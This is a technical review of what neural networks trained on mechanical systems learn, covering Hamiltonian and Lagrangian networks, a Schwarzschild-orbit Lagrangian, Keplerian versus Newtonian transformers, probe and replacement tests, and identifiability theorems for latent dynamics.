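Ober-Blöbaum and Offen use this kind of distortion on purpose. Their method learns an altered Lagrangian whose difference from the physical one cancels the integrator's error. In a pendulum test with a large time step of 0.5, their method used only positions but predicted the motion more accurately than a model trained on exact velocities and accelerations to learn the physical Lagrangian. A correction formula then recovers an approximation to the physical Lagrangian from the altered one.

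### Learning the symplectic form

The restriction to canonical coordinates is sometimes weaker than it looks. Consider again the spring in the variables a = x + p and b = x − p. If a Hamiltonian network treats a as the position and b as the momentum, it can predict the motion exactly with

H = −(5a² + 6ab + 5b²)/4.

The learned scalar is minus twice the energy because the change of variables multiplies areas by −2. But no single constant factor works for the two particles of unequal mass, because each particle would need a different one.

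Researchers can instead let the network learn the symplectic form together with H. *Poisson-Dirac Neural Networks for Modeling Coupled Dynamical Systems across Domains* (2024) describes Neural Symplectic Forms, a method of this kind that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 and that works in arbitrary coordinates. *Node Embedding from Neural Hamiltonian Orbits in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) sets out the calculation. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the coordinates. A second network outputs one number fᵢ for each coordinate, and the program fills a matrix W with the differences

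Wᵢⱼ = ∂fⱼ/∂zᵢ − ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ.

The motion is then ż = W⁻¹∇H. Swapping i and j reverses the sign of each entry of W, and this antisymmetry keeps H constant. For a and b, setting f₁ = −b/2 and f₂ = 0 gives the correct motion with the ordinary energy as H.

The method still needs coordinates that fix the full state, and it is less able to single out one scalar, since doubling both W and H leaves the motion unchanged. For the two oscillators, the network could learn E with one form or E' with another, and the researcher's labels would no longer determine which.

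### A Lagrangian for orbits around a black hole

Caglar, Kalabalik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, examined what a network had learned in a case where the textbook Lagrangian has a direct physical meaning. The Schwarzschild metric is Einstein's description of the space and time around a mass that does not rotate. For an orbit in a plane, the standard Lagrangian is

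L = ½[−(1 − rₛ/r)ṫ² + (1 − rₛ/r)⁻¹ṙ² + r²φ̇²],

where r is the distance from the centre, φ is the angle around it, and t is the time on a distant clock. The dots stand for rates of change by the orbiting particle's own clock, and rₛ is the Schwarzschild radius, which marks the edge of the black hole. Every term contains the square of one velocity. The velocity Hessian of this L is the metric itself, so a researcher who found this form in a network could read the geometry of spacetime from it.

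The network learned from 120,000 simulated states at distances of 25 to 150 Schwarzschild radii from the centre. On eight test orbits it reproduced precession, the slow turning of an elliptical orbit, and time dilation, the difference between the two clocks. Energy and angular momentum stayed constant to within a few per cent. The average error in distance from the centre was 4.77 ± 4.41 Schwarzschild radii, for orbits between about 29 and 140 radii out. Errors built up over time, and one nearly circular orbit became more elongated. For the most distant orbits, the predicted time dilation was visibly wrong. Mercury orbits the Sun at about 20 million times the Sun's Schwarzschild radius, far outside the training range.

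The learned Lagrangian did not have the standard form. Its velocity Hessian had cross terms linking ṫ with φ̇ and ṙ with φ̇. At zero velocity, where the standard Lagrangian is zero everywhere, the learned one still varied strongly with r and slightly with φ. Caglar and colleagues conclude that extracting the metric would require further constraints on the network. One candidate is to allow only terms quadratic in the velocities. They note that, under this restriction, only constant multiples of the standard Lagrangian give the right orbits.

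The training set-up ruled out a simple rescaling of the textbook Lagrangian, so the network could not have learned that instead of the exotic alternative. To make training work, the researchers rescaled positions and velocities independently, which amounts to using a different unit of time for each coordinate. They then applied the usual acceleration formula to the rescaled quantities. Their own derivation shows that the formula would need extra factors for the standard Lagrangian, rewritten in these variables, to give the right accelerations.

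The test at zero velocity also used states outside the training data, because a real particle always has ṫ greater than 1. The position-dependent term found at ṫ = 0 may therefore reflect extrapolation. The orbits had errors of several Schwarzschild radii, so they do not establish that the learned function is exactly equivalent to the standard one. The firm result is that the learned function gave fairly accurate orbits, but the metric was not readable from it.

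### Why a constant Lagrangian can fit any data

Some methods train on the Euler-Lagrange equation directly. They insert the observed motion and penalise any difference between d/dt(∂L/∂q̇) and ∂L/∂q. If L is a constant, both terms are zero for every motion, so the network can reach zero penalty without learning anything.

A milder version of the problem affects Lagrangians that aren't constant. Dividing L by 100 also divides the remaining difference by 100, so an imperfect network can lower its penalty just by shrinking L.

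The original Lagrangian networks avoid this problem because their training compares predicted and observed accelerations. Ober-Blöbaum and Offen explain that inverting M assumes M is invertible, which it is not when L is constant. In practice, Cranmer and colleagues use a pseudoinverse, a substitute that exists for every matrix. For a constant L, it gives an acceleration of zero, which disagrees with the data and incurs a large penalty.

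Comparing accelerations requires acceleration data, however, and many recordings contain only positions. Methods for such recordings usually go back to the Euler-Lagrange equation, in a version that uses three successive positions, and add a term to exclude trivial solutions:

- Ober-Blöbaum and Offen fix the phase-space volume that L assigns to a standard block of positions and velocities at a nonzero value. They also suggest a simpler alternative, which is to fix the momentum at one chosen state.
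- Hansen, Celledoni and Tapley (2025), in *Learning mechanical systems from real-world data using discrete forced Lagrangian dynamics*, add a penalty wherever the determinant of the velocity Hessian is smaller than 10 in absolute value.
- Lishkova, Scherer and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Lagrangian Neural Networks with Automatic Symmetry Discovery*, add a cost for Lagrangians whose equations have no well-defined next position, which also steers training away from constants.

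These terms rule out useless answers but don't select the textbook one. The 10 in Hansen and colleagues' method is arbitrary. For a spring with a mass of 1, the Lagrangian would have to be at least ten times its usual size to avoid the penalty, and the learned energy would be too large by the same factor. The volume condition also still allows total time derivatives to be added to the Lagrangian.

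Lishkova and colleagues point out that a Lagrangian without symmetry can describe a highly symmetric system. They narrow the choice of Lagrangian further by searching during training for shifts, rotations and scalings that leave the learned Lagrangian unchanged, and they derive a conserved quantity from each symmetry they find.

### Fixing the form of the potential

Good predictions do not guarantee that a network's terms have the right values, even when the terms have familiar names. *PHAST* (Bhardwaj and Bajaj, 2026) presents a network with separate parts for mass, potential energy and damping. It includes a small experiment on a frictionless double pendulum to study when such parts match the real system. The true mass matrix has entries 2, 1 and cos(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of the two arms. The true potential is −2g cos θ₁ − g cos θ₂, with g = 9.81. Training penalised any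 failure of the learned mass and potential to satisfy the equations of motion.

| What the network learned | Error in mass matrix | Error in slope of potential |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, with the true potential given | 0.011 to 0.306 | – |
| Potential, with the true mass given | – | 0.094 |
| Both, with no restriction on the potential | 2.23 to 2.37 | 6.73 to 6.93 |
| Both, with the potential fixed as −g₁ cos θ₁ − g₂ cos θ₂ | 0.035 to 0.089 | 0.066 to 0.082 |
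| Both, with the potential built from a sparse set of functions | 1.79 | 12.05 |

The ranges cover two designs for the mass matrix, and each figure is an average of only two runs. With both parts free, the predicted trajectories were accurate but the parameters were badly wrong. Fixing the form of the potential, while still learning its two coefficients, brought the errors close to zero, but a general preference for few terms did not help.

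Bhardwaj and Bajaj attribute the failure to gauge freedom, including the freedom to add a total time derivative to the Lagrangian. That addition can't be the cause here, because it would produce a term proportional to velocity, which a model made only of a mass matrix and a potential doesn't have.

The overall scale is a more likely cause. Multiplying the mass matrix and the potential by the same number leaves the motion unchanged, and using a small number reduces the training penalty. The true matrix has a size between 2.24 and 2.65 by the measure used in the table, so an error of 2.23 to 2.37 is about what a matrix shrunk almost to zero would give. Fixing the form of the potential does not prevent this shrinking, since g₁ and g₂ can shrink too. Something besides the penalty, perhaps the starting values of the coefficients, must have set the scale in the successful runs.

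Bhardwaj and Bajaj found a similar gap between prediction and recovery for a pendulum with air drag that varied with its angle. With no limit on the learned drag, the forecast error was 0.162, but the learned drag had an R² of −40.9 against the true drag, far worse than guessing the average everywhere. When they capped the variable part of the learned drag at 0.5, the forecast error was similar, at 0.175, and R² rose to 0.465. Caps of 0.25 and 1 both gave a negative R². The true size of the variation in the simulator was also 0.5, so the researchers needed to know roughly how much the drag varied before they could recover it.

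## Which formulation does a network adopt when it is free to choose?

The networks in the previous section had to express motion through a Hamiltonian, a Lagrangian or an area-preserving map. Most networks don't have this constraint. Researchers have studied which formulation such networks learn by examining small ones trained on springs, pendulums and planets, where physicists already know several correct formulations to look for.

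### A rule assembled from 172 terms

Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, built a network called MASS (Multiple AI Scalar Scientists) that can express Hamilton's equations, Lagrange's equation and many others. It receives a position x and a velocity v and predicts the acceleration in two stages. A separate small network for each physical system turns x and v into one number, S. A final layer, shared by all the systems, then combines derivatives of S into an acceleration. The function S can therefore differ between a pendulum and a planet, but the rule that computes acceleration from S has to be the same.

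Sₓ is the derivative of S with respect to x, Sᵥᵥ is the second derivative with respect to v, and so on. The final layer builds its terms from four vectors (x, v, Sₓ and Sᵥ) and six matrices (Sₓₓ, Sᵥᵥ, Sₓᵥ and their inverses). Each term is a vector alone or a vector multiplied by one or two matrices. There are 4 + 6 × 4 + 6 × 6 × 4 = 172 terms, and training sets a weight for each.

Hamilton's form needs only one of these terms:

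v̇ = −Sₓ.

Lagrange's form, which the Lagrangian networks of the previous section have built in, needs two:

v̇ = Sᵥᵥ⁻¹(Sₓ − Sₓᵥv).

For a mass of 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, S = ½v² + ½x² in Hamilton's form and S = ½v² − ½x² in Lagrange's form both give v̇ = −x.

A network trained on this spring alone adopted neither formulation. After 10,000 training steps, it still took 42 terms to account for 99% of the size of its final-layer weights. This is because the second derivatives of a quadratic S are constants, so Sₓₓx, Sᵥᵥ⁻¹x and dozens of other terms are all multiples of x, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

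Training on more physical systems narrows the choice of formulation. Fu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They started with the spring and added another system every 10,000 steps: a pendulum, a body falling in a straight line towards a star, a spring whose mass moves near the speed of light, and two invented systems. The average number of important terms fell as they added systems, but was still above six at the end.

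Fu and colleagues classified each network by fitting its learned S with c₁T + c₂V, where T is the kinetic and V the potential energy. They called the network Hamiltonian if c₁ and c₂ had the same sign, as in the energy T + V, and Lagrangian if the signs differed, as in T − V. More than 90% of networks were Hamiltonian on the spring or the pendulum, but most were Lagrangian from the falling body onwards.

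This test depends only on S, not on the rule that turns S into motion. Suppose the final layer computes w·Sᵥᵥ⁻¹Sₓ, which is Lagrange's first term with an adjustable weight w. When T = ½v², any S = c₁T + c₂V gives an acceleration of w(c₂/c₁)V′, where V′ is the slope of the potential. This is correct when w = −c₁/c₂, regardless of the signs of c₁ and c₂. A network can therefore have an S that looks like an energy and still use Lagrange's combination of derivatives. Fu and colleagues also found that many learned functions had nearly straight contours, which puts them on the border between the two classes.

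### What the inputs decide

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up favours the Lagrangian formulation. They write that the coordinates "forbid" a Hamiltonian from fitting well, because the networks receive velocities while Hamilton's equations require momenta. For this reason, they call the shift to Lagrangian forms "not extremely surprising".

The explanation covers only some of the systems. The spring, the pendulum and the falling body all have a mass of 1, so their velocity equals their momentum and both forms fit exactly. The shift began with the falling body, where the inputs do not rule out Hamilton's form.

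Even for the fast-moving spring, the inputs exclude less than one might expect. Its acceleration is −x(1 − v²)^(3/2), in units where the speed of light is 1. The function

S = ½x²(1 − v²)^(3/2)

gives exactly this acceleration through v̇ = −Sₓ. In fact, the same trick works for any motion along a line, since one can always integrate the acceleration over x to get a suitable S. Such an S usually violates Hamilton's other equation, ẋ = ∂H/∂p, but the experiment does not test that equation because Fu and colleagues take ẋ = v as given.

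With two coordinates the trick can fail. For small swings of a double pendulum with equal masses and arms of length 1, the angles obey

θ̈₁ = −2gθ₁ + gθ₂ and θ̈₂ = 2gθ₁ − 2gθ₂.

No single function S can give both accelerations as its slopes, because θ₂ appears in the first acceleration with a factor of g, while θ₁ appears in the second with a factor of 2g. The two particles of unequal mass in the previous section had the same problem. This choice of inputs therefore rules out Hamilton's one-term form.

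In a second test, Fu and colleagues examined the rule as well as S. They computed Lagrange's two terms from each network's S, then tried to split the network's output into two parts that matched them. For Hamilton's form, they used the single term −Sₓ. The scores below are R² values averaged over the accurate networks.

| System | Lagrange's terms | Hamilton's term |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-moving spring | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
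| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The largest gap is for the double pendulum, where Hamilton's term could not have been right. The near-tie for the fast-moving spring is consistent with both forms being possible there. The two invented systems are better evidence of a real preference, since each moves along a line and Hamilton's term could have fitted it. However, part of the gap for these systems may come from the method, because the researchers could adjust how the output was divided when there were two terms but not when there was only one.

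Fu and colleagues conclude that their networks do not appear to point to a third description of mechanics. Yet the 172 terms include other exact rules, such as v̇ = Sₓₓx. For a pendulum with acceleration −sin x, this rule requires Sₓₓ = −(sin x)/x, and the resulting S has no formula in elementary functions. The rule predicts every swing correctly, even though S is neither the energy nor the usual Lagrangian.

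One of their own networks came close to a rule of this kind. After training on four systems, it used the same six or seven terms for all of them, each of which was x multiplied by one or two second derivatives of S. For a spring, Sₓ is a multiple of x, so some of these terms coincide with Lagrange's, but for a pendulum they generally do not. Fu and colleagues suspect that the terms were left over from the first phase of training, when the network was trained only on the spring. When they put the harder systems first, terms containing Sₓ and v became more prominent, so the form a network adopts can depend on the order of its training data.

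### Do separate runs agree on a theory?

Fu and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. They trained 50 networks on the same system and recorded how much each of the 172 terms contributed to the output at 512 states. For each network, they found the single pattern across states that accounted for the most variation in these contributions. In most networks, this pattern accounted for over 90% of the variation, and it was strongly correlated between networks, even though their individual weights differed greatly.

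An appendix to the paper reports that, for the four simpler systems, the pattern corresponds mainly to the true acceleration. The contributions in each network have to add up to the acceleration, since that is what the network learned to output. A network with S = T + V and another with S = T − V would therefore agree just as strongly, as would a network that used v̇ = Sₓₓx. The correlation confirms that the networks give the same correct answers, but it does not show that they learned the same theory.

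For the more complex systems, the shared pattern did not always match the acceleration. Fu and colleagues leave open what it means there.

### Two transformers for one orbit

How much past data a network receives can also affect which formulation it adopts. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits of a planet around a fixed sun. They wanted to know why an earlier transformer, trained by Vafa and colleagues, had predicted such orbits well without any apparent trace of gravitational force.

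Each simulated orbit consisted of 100 positions at intervals of 0.2, in units where the gravitational constant times the sun's mass is 1. The orbits were ellipses with a semi-major axis (half the longest diameter) between 0.5 and 2. Their eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long, thin ellipse, ranged from 0 to 0.8. The networks received coordinates as continuous numbers. During training, the researchers added noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors.

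The researchers varied the context length, the number of past positions available for each prediction. With a context of two, a linear probe recovered the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999, while probes for the dimensions and direction of the ellipse scored only about 0.9. With a context of 100, the score for force fell to about 0.9 and the scores for the ellipse rose to about 0.998. Intermediate contexts gave intermediate scores. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian network predicted long stretches of an orbit more accurately.

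The near-perfect score for force is less informative than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, the acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

If a network holds its two inputs and an accurate prediction, a simple linear combination of the three therefore gives an estimate of the force, however the network calculated the prediction. For a circular orbit of radius 1 and a step of 0.2, this estimate is within 0.4% of the true value. It is much less accurate when a planet passes close to the sun on an elongated orbit, so it may not account for the whole score.

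The scores of about 0.9 also mean that each network carried a good deal of information about the other's quantities. Internò and colleagues make a similar point about Liu and colleagues' work. Their orbital transformer from the first section had none of the added restrictions, yet a linear probe predicted the force far more accurately from its activations than from the raw inputs (correlations of 0.91 and 0.45). They conclude that ordinary training already produces an approximate encoding of force.

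Liu and colleagues read these quantities from the activations but did not alter them to see whether the predictions changed. A network can encode a quantity without using it, as with the pendulum energy in the first section. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained planetary transformers with extra labels for force, energy or angular momentum. The angular-momentum labels improved the forecasts, but the researchers warn that reading a physical quantity more accurately does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

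### Orbital elements as state variables

For one planet and a fixed sun, the shape of the orbit and a rule for timing are together equivalent to Newton's law. The Keplerian network has therefore learned a form of the law, although it may look as if it has learned only the shape of an orbit.

A planet that moves in a plane has four state variables, its position (x, y) and its velocity (vx, vy). Let r be its distance from the sun. From these variables one can compute the energy E and angular momentum h, both per unit of mass, and a vector **A**:

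E = ½(vx² + vy²) − 1/r

h = x·vy − y·vx

**A** = (h·vy − x/r, −h·vx − y/r)

Gravity leaves E, h and the Laplace-Runge-Lenz vector **A** constant. The acceleration in the y direction is −y/r³, so h·vy changes at the rate −hy/r³. x/r changes at the same rate, so the difference between the two, which is one component of **A**, is constant. The other component works in the same way.

The shape of the orbit follows from the scalar product of **A** with the position, which is h² − r. Let e be the length of **A**, and let α be the angle between **A** and the direction of the planet. The product is then also equal to e·r·cos α, so

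r = h² / (1 + e cos α).

For e below 1, this is the equation of an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The length of **A** is the eccentricity e, and **A** points toward the planet's closest approach. The semi-major axis is a = −1/(2E), and the semi-minor axis is b = a√(1 − e²).

Three numbers (a, e and the direction of **A**) thus fix the ellipse. A fourth gives the planet's place on it. Astronomers use an angle M, the mean anomaly, which is zero at closest approach and grows at a constant rate. To find the position for a given M, one solves

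u − e sin u = M

for u. The planet is then at a distance a(cos u − e) from the sun along the ellipse's long axis and b sin u across it. The rates of change of these two distances give the velocity.

The four numbers are called orbital elements. They are state variables too, because the elements and the position and velocity determine each other. (Circular orbits need slightly different labels because they have no point of closest approach, and the sign of h is needed to distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise motion.) In these variables, the law of motion is that a, e and the direction of **A** stay constant while M grows at the rate a^(−3/2). The law contains no force, like the first section's description of the spring by a fixed r and a steadily advancing φ.

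Suppose a planet is at (1, 0) with velocity (0, 1.2). Then E = −0.28, h = 1.2 and **A** = (0.44, 0), so a is about 1.79 and b about 1.60. After a time of 0.2, M has grown from 0 to 0.084, which gives u = 0.149 and a position of (0.980, 0.238). Solving Newton's equation over the same interval gives the same position.

Liu and colleagues probed for a, b and **A**, but not M. But the network also receives the planet's latest position, which determines M once the ellipse and the direction of travel are known. A network that combined this information with the right timing rule would have an equivalent formulation of Newton's law for these orbits. The probes tested for the ellipse but not for the timing rule, although accurate predictions at equal intervals require that rule or an equivalent.

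Systems other than planets can also be described by constants. If a system's law does not change with time and its motion can be followed indefinitely forward and backward in time, one can label each trajectory by its state at time zero. The label never changes, and together with the time it determines every later state. Saltzis and Tefas (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, used this idea to build a network that converts a state and a time into a set of constants, then converts the constants back into the state at any other time. They trained it on a spring, a pendulum and the Hénon-Heiles system, whose motion can be chaotic.

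Saltzis and Tefas proved that different sets of constants can give equally accurate predictions, because any time-independent canonical transformation turns one such set into another. A network could therefore describe orbits with constants that no astronomer uses. In their experiments the constants were still fairly easy to interpret, since polynomials of degree four or less recovered the energy from them with an R² of at least 0.944.

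### A push and a third body

The Keplerian and Newtonian descriptions agree only while the sun's gravity is the sole force. If an engine slows the planet in the example from a speed of 1.2 to 1 at the point (1, 0), its new orbit is a circle of radius 1. A network that extended an ellipse fitted to the planet's earlier positions would instead predict that the planet moves out to a distance of 2.57.

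A third body also breaks the rule that the ellipse stays fixed. Orbital elements remain valid state variables, though, because any position and velocity still correspond to an ellipse, the one the planet would follow if the disturbance stopped. What has to change is the law. If **g** is the extra acceleration, the energy changes at the rate **v** · **g**. Since E = −1/(2a), the semi-major axis changes at the rate

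ȧ = 2a² **v** · **g**.

A thrust of 0.01 along the planet's motion at the start of the example would make *a* grow at about 0.077. Without a disturbance, **g** is zero and *a* is constant again. Astronomers calculate orbits this way, but Newton's form is easier to extend because one just adds **g** to the sun's pull.

The two-position network does not automatically share this advantage of Newton's formulation. It was trained on orbits in which only the sun exerted a force, so nothing in its training would teach it to account for a third body or a continuing thrust. It should recover from a brief push sooner than the Keplerian network, because both of its inputs would soon come from the new orbit. If the sun's mass changed, however, the longer context would be better. Two positions don't contain enough information to work out how strongly the sun pulls, so the two-position network has to rely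 on the value from its training, whereas a longer record contains enough to work out the new value.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the underlying mechanism to predict situations far from its training data, but they did not test either network in such situations. They still regard the Keplerian network as achieving its accuracy by "merely fitting complex curves to historical data". In the conference version of *From Kepler to Newton*, they call the Newtonian model the "veridical" one.

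Liu is more generous in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the same work, and counts the Keplerian model as a valid model of the world. Liu points out that people can predict where a ball will land by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations, but objects that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion. Saltzis and Tefas's result qualifies this objection, since suitable constants exist for chaotic systems too. They are much harder to compute from past positions, however, because chaotic trajectories do not follow a simple family of curves such as ellipses.

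The criticism that this is curve-fitting is therefore fair if the aim is a law that covers new forces, but it is less fair for the orbits in the experiment, because an ellipse with the right timing describes them completely.

### Four tests for a numerical method

Kantamneni and colleagues had asked a related question in 2024, about which calculation a transformer uses to predict a spring. They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on frictionless springs of different frequencies. Write the state as a pair s = (x, v). The law is then ṡ = Ks, where K is a table of four numbers. For the spring in the first section, its rows are (0, 1) and (−4, 0). The researchers considered three standard ways of predicting the next state, each with a quantity that should appear in the activations:

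- A linear multistep method adds up several past states and their rates of change with fixed weights. It uses KΔt.
- A Taylor expansion multiplies the current state by 1 + KΔt + (KΔt)²/2 and so on, stopping after a few terms. It uses powers of KΔt, and the researchers looked for the third.
- The matrix exponential, written e^(KΔt), is the sum of the whole infinite series. It gives the exact table of four numbers that the first section used to advance the spring.

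The training data gave the matrix exponential an advantage because it included time steps as long as a full cycle, and the first two methods are accurate only for short steps. For a stiffness of 4 and a step of 1, the first entry of the exact table is cos 2, or about −0.42, while a Taylor expansion that stops at the squared term gives −1.

Kantamneni and colleagues then applied four tests to each method. First, they checked whether a linear probe could read the method's quantity from the activations. Second, they checked whether more accurate networks encoded the quantity better. Third, they reversed the probe to measure how much of the activations the quantity could explain. Fourth, they replaced a network's activations with values reconstructed from that quantity alone and checked whether the network could still predict the spring's motion.

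| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² for reading the quantity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Best R² for explaining the activations | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

The replacement test is the strongest of the four because it changes the activations the network computes with. In another version, the researchers rebuilt the activations for a different time step or frequency, and the predictions followed the new values most closely when they used the matrix exponential to do so.

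The other two methods also scored well above zero, but the networks may not have used them. Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and tested them for the other two quantities. The scores for reading the quantities from the activations and for explaining the activations were close to those from the real networks. The three quantities are mathematically related, so a network that contains one will appear to contain the others to some extent.

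A failed replacement is harder to interpret. The researchers first developed their tests on a simpler task, in which a network had to work out a constant w from examples of y = wx. Replacing the encoded w changed the output as intended in only 4 of 25 networks, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. Some of those 16 networks may have calculated the answer without w, as the first section explained, while others may have stored w in a way that the replacement missed.

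### Methods missing from the list

A quantity related to the matrix exponential could also produce a high score for the matrix exponential itself. One method that was not on the list uses only positions. For a frictionless spring of frequency ω,

next x = 2cos(ωΔt) × current x − previous x.

This follows from a trigonometric identity and is exact for any time step. For the spring in the first section, the factor is 1.960, and the positions 1 and 0.980 correctly give 1.960 × 0.980 − 1 = 0.921 as the next position. The method uses the current and previous positions as its state variables, so the network does not need the velocity. Since cos(ωΔt) is also an entry in the matrix exponential, a probe for that matrix would find this entry in a network that used this method. The replacement test is evidence against this alternative but does not rule it out, and Kantamneni and colleagues accept that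 other methods may operate alongside the matrix exponential.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues, 2025) studied transformers as methods of this kind, which predict from weighted past values. A transformer combines past inputs through a step called attention, whose weights cannot be negative and always add up to 1. The formula above needs a positive weight and a negative one. Duthé and colleagues show that a single attention step alone cannot represent such a combination and smooths the motion too much. That limit does not apply directly to the networks of Kantamneni and colleagues, which had other components and, in most cases, several layers.

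Duthé and colleagues found that when some state variables of a nonlinear system are hidden, attention can instead gather past values of the visible variables into a substitute for the full state. A probe for a hidden velocity could miss this substitute, even if the substitute determines the velocity exactly.

When Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their analysis on springs with friction, the probe scores fell to 0.51 for the multistep method, 0.25 for the Taylor expansion and 0.54 for the matrix exponential. Together, the three quantities explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. The researchers suspect that the networks used a method that was not on their list of candidates. They also suggest that damped motion may need less precision because it dies away, and that the tables are harder to encode because more of their entries vary.

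A transformer trained only on springs with weak friction could nevertheless predict the motion of springs with strong friction once it was given part of their motion as input. With weak friction a spring swings back and forth as it slows down, while with strong friction it returns to rest without swinging, and the textbook solutions use different functions for the two cases. Kantamneni and colleagues infer that the transformer used one method for both, but none of their tests could identify that method.

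Later work still requires researchers to name a candidate in advance. Liu and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their probes for force and ellipses. *LAWFUL* (2026) presents a test of whether a transformer uses a law that the researcher supplies, and applies the test to the Doppler relation, which links an object's speed to a shift in wave frequency. The paper leaves open how to choose between candidate laws or discover one that nobody has proposed.

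## How far do data determine the variables a network uses?

A pendulum's state consists of its angle θ and its angular velocity ω. If k stands for the acceleration due to gravity divided by the length, the law of motion is

θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −k sin θ.

Now replace ω with w = ω + θ². The change loses no information, since ω = w − θ², and the law becomes

θ̇ = w − θ² and ẇ = −k sin θ + 2θ(w − θ²).

Suppose that two networks learn to predict video of the pendulum. Each has an encoder that turns frames into two latent variables, a middle part that advances these variables in time, and a decoder that turns them back into frames. One network uses θ and ω, and the other uses θ and w. If each network's middle part and decoder suit its own variables, the two predict exactly the same frames. Training compares only predicted and true frames, so it gives no reason to prefer either network. The same argument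 applies to any invertible function of θ and ω. (Mathematicians call the relation between the two sets of dynamics a conjugacy.)

Identifiability is the extent to which data determine a model's variables or parameters. An identifiability theorem lists assumptions and the changes of variables that remain possible under them. The mildest changes are reordering the variables (permutation), changing their units (scaling) and moving their zero points (shift). An affine map can also mix the variables by adding multiples of one to another. A general smooth map can also change them nonlinearly, as the θ² term does.

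### Why independence is not enough

Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that requiring the latent variables to be statistically independent, so that the value of one gives no information about the others, does not determine the variables if the data may depend on them in a nonlinear way. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for methods that try to separate the factors behind unlabelled images.

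An example shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. Their joint density depends only on the distance r from the origin. Now rotate every point about the origin by an angle of r²:

z₁′ = z₁ cos r² − z₂ sin r² and z₂′ = z₁ sin r² + z₂ cos r².

This swirl moves each point along its own circle and preserves areas, so the density stays the same. The new variables are again independent and normal, but each is a nonlinear mixture of both old variables. With a suitable decoder, they produce the same images with the same probabilities. The same construction works for other independent continuous variables, because we can first convert each one separately into a normal variable.

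A collection of separate images therefore can't settle which variables produced it. Recordings over time and experiments under several conditions can narrow the choice.

### Time structure and interventions

Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, assume that each hidden state is a function g of the previous one, plus Gaussian noise that has the same covariance everywhere and affects every direction in the state space. Different states must produce different noise-free observations, the functions must be smooth, and g must be invertible near at least one state. Under these conditions, any two models that fit the data perfectly differ only by an affine map.

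The swirl fails here because it would bend the oval Gaussian cloud of possible next states into a non-Gaussian shape. Rotations and stretches remain possible because they turn one Gaussian cloud into another. The theorem does not cover a pendulum without noise, for which θ and w are still as good as θ and ω.

Noise whose variance changes can narrow the choice further. *On the Identifiability of Regime-Switching Models with Multi-Lag Dependencies* (2026) studies systems that switch between regimes with different dynamics. It assumes that the latent variables are independent of one another given the previous state and the current regime, and that the observations are a piecewise linear function of these variables. According to Tolle and colleagues, if the noise variances differ between regimes, the data determine the latent variables up to permutation, scaling and shift. Suppose two variables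 have noise variances of 1 and 1 in one regime and 1 and 4 in another. Rotating the variables by 45° keeps their noises uncorrelated in the first regime but makes them correlated in the second, which violates the independence assumption.

Interventions achieve the same without a change of regime. An intervention sets a latent variable to a chosen value, whatever its value would otherwise have been. Tolle and colleagues add two conditions to their affine result. For every pair of latent variables, some experiment must intervene on exactly one of them, and every state must remain possible in every experiment. The latent variables are then determined up to permutation, scaling and shift. x₁ stops depending on the past when an experimenter sets it, but a mixture such as x₁ + x₂ still depends on the past through x₂.

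The researchers tested this on a simulated nerve cell with two hidden variables, which a network had to infer from four observed ones. With interventions in the training data, a nonlinear model recovered the cell's repeating cycle. A linear model produced a spiral instead, because no linear law could describe the cell. Before scoring the inferred variables, they matched their order, scale and zero point to those of the true variables, because the theorem does not determine these.

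### Environments, sparsity and symmetry

An experimenter who can't set a hidden variable may still be able to record pendulums with different lengths or damping. *Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) uses such differences. Its network infers the constants that characterise an environment from a few sample recordings, then uses them to predict other recordings from the same environment.

They prove that d constants are identifiable up to permutation, scaling and shift if there are at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes that the constants have independent normal distributions given the samples, and that different starting states and constants produce different recordings. If the network has room for more than d constants, the extra ones encode only noise, so the number of constants can also be recovered.

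For m state variables, the corresponding theorem requires at least 2m + 1 environments and determines the variables up to their order and a separate invertible function of each. A learned variable could be θ + θ³, but not a mixture of θ and ω. The theorem also assumes that the next values of the state variables are independent given the current state and the samples. This condition is hard to meet for a pendulum, because uncertainty about the damping affects the next angle and the next angular velocity together.

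In tests on a driven, damped pendulum, the method's predicted states had an average correlation of 1.00 with the true ones, and its constants scored 0.98. MoNODE, an earlier method without such a guarantee, scored 0.23 for states and 0.30 for constants, and its prediction error was 13 times as large. IDF, another method, recovered the states well (0.98) when given whole recordings, but not the constants (0.04). When it was used to predict the future instead, its error rose from 0.38 to 12.6. Identifying the state is therefore not enough for an accurate forecast if the constants are wrong.

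The theorems apply to a model that fits the data perfectly, and training may not produce one. When Ye and colleagues left out the warm-up phase of training, the correlation for the states fell to 0.26.

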